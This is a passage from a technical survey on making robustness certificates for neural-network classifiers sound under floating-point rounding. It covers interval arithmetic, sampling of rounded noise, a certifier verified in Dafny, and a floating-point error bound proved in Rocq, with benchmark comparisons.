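Unlike a failed attack, a proof of soundness covers every input, provided the program and the computer behave as the proof assumes. The false certificates in the earlier sections arose where those assumptions failed, so researchers have extended their proofs to cover more of the actual computation. Any part of the computation that a proof leaves out could still produce a false certificate.

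### Interval arithmetic for the certified radius

Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius would not stop the rounding search attack, because rounding errors grow with the numbers involved. In the most extreme example by Jin and colleagues, the radius is near 3 × 10¹⁶. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 4 apart, so a single rounding can add as much as 2.

Subtracting a fixed percentage fails too, because two large numbers may almost cancel. Suppose w·x is 100.6 and b is −100. The three-digit computer from the earlier sections stores 100.6 as 101 and gets a score of 1 instead of 0.6, which makes the radius two-thirds too large.

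Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic instead, because it computes a separate error bound for each input. Their theorem applies to any method of computing a certified radius that is sound in exact arithmetic. If the program replaces every step, such as an addition or a square root, with an interval version that rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, the final interval contains the exact radius. Its lower limit is therefore a sound certificate. The proof is a short induction showing that the first intervals contain the exact values and that each step preserves this property.

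For the linear classifier with w = (1, 1) and the input (2, 2), the exact radius is 4/√2 ≈ 2.828. Ordinary rounding on the three-digit computer gave 2.84, which was too large. Interval arithmetic places √2 between 1.41 and 1.42 and the quotient between 2.81 and 2.84, so the certifier returns 2.81. In the example where two numbers almost cancel, the score lies between 0 and 1. The certifier correctly returns a radius of 0, because three digits are too few to show that the score is above 0.

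When Jin and colleagues repeated their attack on random linear classifiers with these radii, its success rate fell to 0% for every number of inputs and under both ways of measuring a perturbation. It had previously levelled off at about 50% under one measure and 5% under the other.

The theorem covers rounding in the calculation of the radius but assumes that the model's scores are exact. A model that rounds its own scores could still misclassify an input just inside a correct radius, and the 0% result means only that the search found no such input. The researchers tested the remedy only on linear classifiers and left its use in neural-network verifiers to future work.

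### Randomized smoothing without rounded noise

Computing the radius with interval arithmetic would not be enough to make randomized smoothing sound, because rounding errors can occur earlier, when the program adds noise to the image. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that a classifier can often use the last digits of a noisy copy to identify the original image.

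Suppose the three-digit computer adds noise to a pixel with the value 0.824. The result is near 0.013 only if the noise is near −0.811, and the computer stores numbers of that size in steps of 0.001. The result can therefore be 0.013 or 0.014, but not 0.0134. If the pixel's value is 0, the result can be 0.0134, because the computer can store noise of 0.0134 exactly.

A base classifier can detect the difference by subtracting 0.824, adding it back, and returning 1 if the result equals the original number and 0 otherwise. If it starts from 0.013, it gets 0.013 again and returns 1. If it starts from 0.0134, the subtraction gives −0.8106, which rounds to −0.811. Adding 0.824 then gives 0.013, so the classifier returns 0.

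Voráček and Hein tried this in ordinary floating-point arithmetic with a pixel value of 210/255, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. The classifier labeled every copy 1, and the certifier returned a radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with the usual confidence bound. But at a pixel value of 0, which is 0.82 away, the classifier labeled only 46% of the copies 1. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts 0 there, so the certificate is false.

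The theorem by Cohen and colleagues relies on an overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, which lets the votes at one image carry information about the other. In floating-point arithmetic, this overlap can almost vanish. Voráček and Hein found that for most pixel values, adding noise has at least a 1% chance of producing a number that could not have come from a second value at most 2/255 away. For a CIFAR-10 image in which half of the 3,072 values are not nearly black, the chance that a noisy copy could also have come from the nearby image is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million.

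Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that recognises noisy copies of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. Its certified accuracy was 100% at a radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The attack needs no gradient search, but the attacker has to design the network and know the test images. They suggest that a dishonest company could attach such a classifier to an ordinary network and use it only near the images it expects an inspector to test.

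#### The repair and its cost

Rounding each noisy copy to the usual 8-bit pixel values removes most of the telltale digits, but it is not quite a proof because a tiny error can still push a value across a rounding threshold. Voráček and Hein roughly estimate that this would affect 14% of noisy ImageNet copies in the 32-bit format. The program that generates the normally distributed noise also makes rounding errors that nobody has bounded.

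They skip the addition and have the program draw the rounded noisy value directly. This is possible because rounding to whole pixel steps leaves only finitely many values. The probability of each value is the area under the normal curve from half a step below it to half a step above. If the noise had a standard deviation of one step, for example, a pixel would keep its value with probability 0.383 and rise by one step with probability 0.242.

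The program computes these probabilities once, in arbitrary precision, and uses 64-bit random integers to choose among the values. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that even one pixel value deviates from the exact distribution is below 4 in a million. The proof assumes only that the random bits behave like fair coin tosses.

Rounding inside the neural network does not affect this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that makes rounding errors, as long as its answers do not depend on earlier inputs. The certificate applies to the smoothed version of the program that actually ran, so a user who moves the network to different hardware needs a new certificate.

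The repair adds very little running time if the program reuses the same noise for all test images. The time per image rises from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds on ImageNet. Drawing new noise for each image takes 31.70 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 129 seconds on ImageNet. Reusing noise does not invalidate any certificate, but one unlucky set of noise can cause errors on several images at once.

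On 500 CIFAR-10 images, switching to the sound procedure changed the certified accuracy of one ordinary network by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius and noise level, and sometimes raised it. The old procedure therefore probably gave nearly correct results for such networks. For the rigged one-pixel classifier, the sound procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is consistent with the class changing at a distance of 0.82. Voráček and Hein failed to reproduce Jin's smoothing attack, and they too suspect that sampling error explains its results.

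Inputs such as sensor readings are not limited to 256 levels. The certifier can first round such an input to a grid, then subtract the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the radius. For an input of 3,072 numbers and a grid spacing of 0.001, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028.

### A certifier verified in Dafny

Leino's certifier could pass tied outputs and underestimate Lipschitz constants because of mistakes in its code, which neither repair above would catch. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved the code correct. The programmer states what each part of the program requires and guarantees, and Dafny rejects the program unless it can prove that the code always meets the guarantee.

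The top-level guarantee is that if the program certifies a list of scores at ε, every input that produces those scores is robust within ε. The program uses exact fractions both to compute upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants and to check each output against them.

#### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The hard part is computing the operator norm of each layer's matrix M. Leino's program uses power iteration, which measures how much M stretches one vector at a time, so its estimate approaches the norm from below.

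Gram iteration works on the matrix itself. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm. It then replaces the matrix with MᵀM, whose operator norm is exactly the square of the old one, and repeats. After n rounds, with Mₙ as the current matrix,

‖M‖ ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

For the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the product MᵀM has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). This product scales the direction (1, 1) by 45 and the direction (1, −1) by 5, so the norm of M is √45 ≈ 6.7082.

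Power iteration from v = (1, 0) gives Mv = (3, 4), so the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ is 5. The next vector, (25, 20), gives a ratio of √(1825/41) ≈ 6.6717. Gram iteration starts at √(9 + 16 + 25) ≈ 7.0711. After one round, the Frobenius norm of MᵀM is √2050 ≈ 45.277, and its square root gives the new estimate, about 6.7288.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
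| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |
| Exact norm | 6.7082 | 6.7082 |

The Gram bound approaches the norm because the Frobenius norm combines all the stretches of a matrix, and repeated squaring makes the largest one dominate. The two squared stretches start at 45 and 5, a ratio of 9. After one round the ratio is 81, and after two it is 6,561.

Both methods are accurate after two rounds here, but only the one that overestimates is safe for a certifier. Power iteration also depends on its starting vector. If it started at (1, −1), every later vector would point the same way, and the estimate would stay at √5 ≈ 2.24 however long it ran. Certified radii based on that estimate would be three times too large. A random start almost never points exactly in such a direction, but a Dafny proof must hold for every possible start.

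The numbers in Gram iteration grow very quickly, so Tobler and colleagues' program rescales the matrix in each round and truncates its entries to 16 decimal places. It then computes how much the truncation could have lowered the norm and adds that amount back. Its square-root routine also errs upwards.

The verified program returns about 2.002 × 10⁻⁵ for the network with a hidden weight of 10⁻⁵, where Leino's program computed a constant of 1.89 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵. For the network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, where Leino's program returned 0, the verified program returns 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far above the true value but safe.

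#### Results and remaining assumptions

The verified program certifies almost as many test images as Leino's, but computing the constants can take hours.

| Model | Test images certified | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Once the constants are available, the verified certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output, regardless of network size. CIFAR-10 takes so long because its images have 3,072 values, and the time needed to multiply matrices grows with roughly the cube of their size.

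The proof assumes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two properties of norms on which Gram iteration relies, all uncontroversial textbook facts. Users must also trust Dafny's verifier and compiler. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its specification leaves out biases, though Tobler and colleagues expect adding them to be straightforward.

A more serious gap is that the specification describes a network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its scores. Dafny cannot detect the rounding because the network runs outside the verified program. Murray's false certificates rely on this gap.

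### A separate allowance for the network's rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot close this gap, because rounding errors do not shrink along with ε. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the real-number network and adds a separate bound on how much the computed scores can differ from the exact ones. He describes this as the first Lipschitz certification method that is both efficient and sound for floating-point networks.

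The argument compares the margin at the original input x with the margin at any other input x′ within ε, in three steps. The exact margin at x may be lower than the computed one by at most E₁. Moving from x to x′ lowers the exact margin by at most L · ε. Finally, the computed margin at x′ may be lower than the exact one by at most E₂. The certifier accepts x if, for every competing class,

computed margin at x > L · ε + E₁ + E₂.

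E₁ concerns one known input, but E₂ has to hold for every input within ε.

In the small network from the first section, the input (2, 2) has a margin over B of 1, and L · ε is 0.75 at ε = 0.3, so the certifier accepts the input if the two error bounds add up to less than 0.25. In the 32-bit format, this network's errors are millions of times smaller than that. Large cancelling biases leave L · ε unchanged but increase E₁ and E₂, so the certifier can catch dangerous rounding errors that a real-number certifier misses.

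#### Computing the error bound

Murray bounds the errors layer by layer. If D is the bound on the error entering a layer, the bound on the error leaving it is

α · D + β.

The factor α is the most the layer can magnify an existing error. For ordinary 32-bit networks, it is almost exactly the layer's operator norm. The term β covers the new rounding errors the layer adds. If every layer had α = 2 and β = 0.001, the bound would be 0.001 after the first layer, 0.003 after the second and 0.007 after the third.

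In practice β differs between layers, because rounding errors are proportional to the numbers being rounded, so the certifier also needs an upper bound on the size of each layer's values. It starts with the input's length plus ε, then at each layer multiplies by the operator norm and adds the length of any bias. It also checks at each layer that no number can exceed the largest the format can store, because the error formulas don't apply after an overflow.

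The rounding part of β grows with the number of terms in each sum. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the relative error bound is about 0.0002 in the 32-bit format. In the 16-bit format it is more than 1.5, which is too large to be useful, so the certifier rejects the model.

These are worst cases, and the actual errors are usually much smaller. Before deployment, a developer can run the same weights in the 64-bit format and measure the difference in the results at x. That difference, plus the very small error bound for the 64-bit run, gives a sound and much tighter value for E₁. Nobody can measure the error at every input within ε, but the developer can also read from the 64-bit run how large the values inside the network are at x. Adding the most that a move of length ε could change them gives tighter limits for the whole region, and so a smaller E₂.

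Murray also made Gram iteration faster by multiplying the matrices in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven bound on the rounding error. The norms for CIFAR-10 now take 19.5 seconds to compute instead of many hours, and they agree with the exact method's norms to about ten significant digits.

#### The cost in certified accuracy

Murray tested the method on the three image classifiers from Tobler's group and on newly trained networks for two other datasets, HIGGS and EMNIST. HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and the two versions used here divide them into 62 and 47 classes. All the networks run in the 32-bit format.

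| Model | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case error bound | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

On five of the six models, the measured version loses less than 1.2 percentage points of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it loses 8.4 points, and without measurements more than half of the certified accuracy disappears.

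The difference comes from the length of the input relative to the radius ε. The error bound grows with the input's length, while the required margin grows with ε. The average CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers. Larger photographs certified at small radii would probably do even worse, though Murray did not test any.

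The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found earlier, including those for ordinary test images on the models with large biases. On those models it certified nothing at the standard radii, which is safe but means that it also rejected the many certificates that may have been true.

#### Comparison with ERAN

A few verifiers already allowed for the network's rounding. One of them is ERAN, from ETH Zürich, which uses bound propagation and widens its bounds after each multiplication. According to Murray, it is the only other public tool of this kind that works on networks of this size. The table compares certified accuracy on the five image models.

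| Model | Murray's certifier, 32-bit with measurements | ERAN, 64-bit | ERAN, 32-bit as released | ERAN, 32-bit as modified by Murray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.01% | 74.46% | 0.00% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.00% | 0.69% |

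ERAN's released 32-bit version also performs its own analysis in 32-bit arithmetic, which adds errors. To make the comparison fairer, Murray changed it to analyse the network in 64-bit arithmetic while allowing for 32-bit rounding in the network's multiplications. The modified version allows too little for rounding in additions, so it is not fully sound, and its figures are higher than a sound version's would be.

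ERAN's task was also easier because it certifies ℓ∞ distances, and Murray chose radii for which the ℓ∞ region fits inside his Euclidean one. However, all five networks were trained with Leino's method, which keeps Lipschitz constants small and so suits Murray's certifier. The comparison is good evidence that adding one error term to the margin reduces performance less than widening bounds throughout a deep network. It does not show which tool would do better on networks trained for bound propagation.

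Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, and the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 on a data-centre graphics card. In the 64-bit format, neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for the network's rounding, so a user who can run the model in that format can avoid nearly all such losses.

#### What the Rocq proof leaves to trust

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. The proof covers the certification test, the error bounds, the checks for oversized numbers, the use of 64-bit measurements and the faster Gram iteration. The axioms it adds are that operator norms exist and have nine standard properties.

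A separate program, about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, produced the experimental results. Murray audited the code and confirmed that its real-number part exactly reproduces the Dafny certifier's outputs on the three image models. This makes a large error unlikely, but testing on ordinary models would not have exposed the faulty mask in Leino's program. In this respect, Murray's certifier offers less assurance than Tobler's, whose proof covers the code that runs.

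The AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the theory, the Rocq proofs and the Python program. Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but it cannot check whether the definitions describe real networks. Murray therefore reviewed the definitions, the axioms and the main theorems.

The definitions assume standard floating-point arithmetic, but some common software departs from it, such as TensorFlow, which replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. Murray extended the theory to this case on paper but not in Rocq, and used other software for the experiments. The written theory also covers sums computed in any order, while the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order. This difference matters when the order on the user's machine is unknown. Neither version covers special hardware that merges several operations into one.

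### Which attacks each remedy rules out

The remedies protect different parts of the computation, and a certifier may need more than one.

| Remedy | False certificates it rules out | False certificates that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic (Jin and colleagues) | Radii that are too large because the certifier rounded its own calculation | Those caused by rounding in the model, by the faulty mask or by power iteration that stops too early |
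| Directly sampled noise (Voráček and Hein) | Those from classifiers that recognise an image by its rounded noise | Those within the stated failure probability, or caused by poor random numbers |
| Dafny-verified code (Tobler and colleagues) | Those from tied outputs, halved or tiny weights, and rounding in the certifier | Those caused by rounding in the network, including large cancelling biases |
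| Floating-point error bound (Murray) | In theory, all those that the Dafny code rules out, and those caused by rounding in the network | Those caused by errors in the Python program or by non-standard arithmetic |

None of these corrects the solvers inside complete verifiers such as MIPVerify. Murray mentions one solver-based verifier, FMIPVerify, that allows for floating-point rounding, but its developers evaluated it on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

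Spoofing remains possible under all four remedies, because each proof concludes that no input within the certified distance gets a different class, and this is true of a spoofed input. Murray's test correctly accepts the small network's spoofed input, (2, 2), at ε = 0.3, because every input within that distance also gets the label A. A certifier with tighter bounds would certify more spoofed inputs, and a complete one would certify every spoofed input that is robust.

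A proof that excludes spoofing would have to refer to the correct label. Voráček and Hein include this label in their definition of certified robustness, but their program does not take it as input. A researcher can compare the prediction with the known label of a test image, but the user of a deployed system relies on the classifier to find the correct label for a new input.
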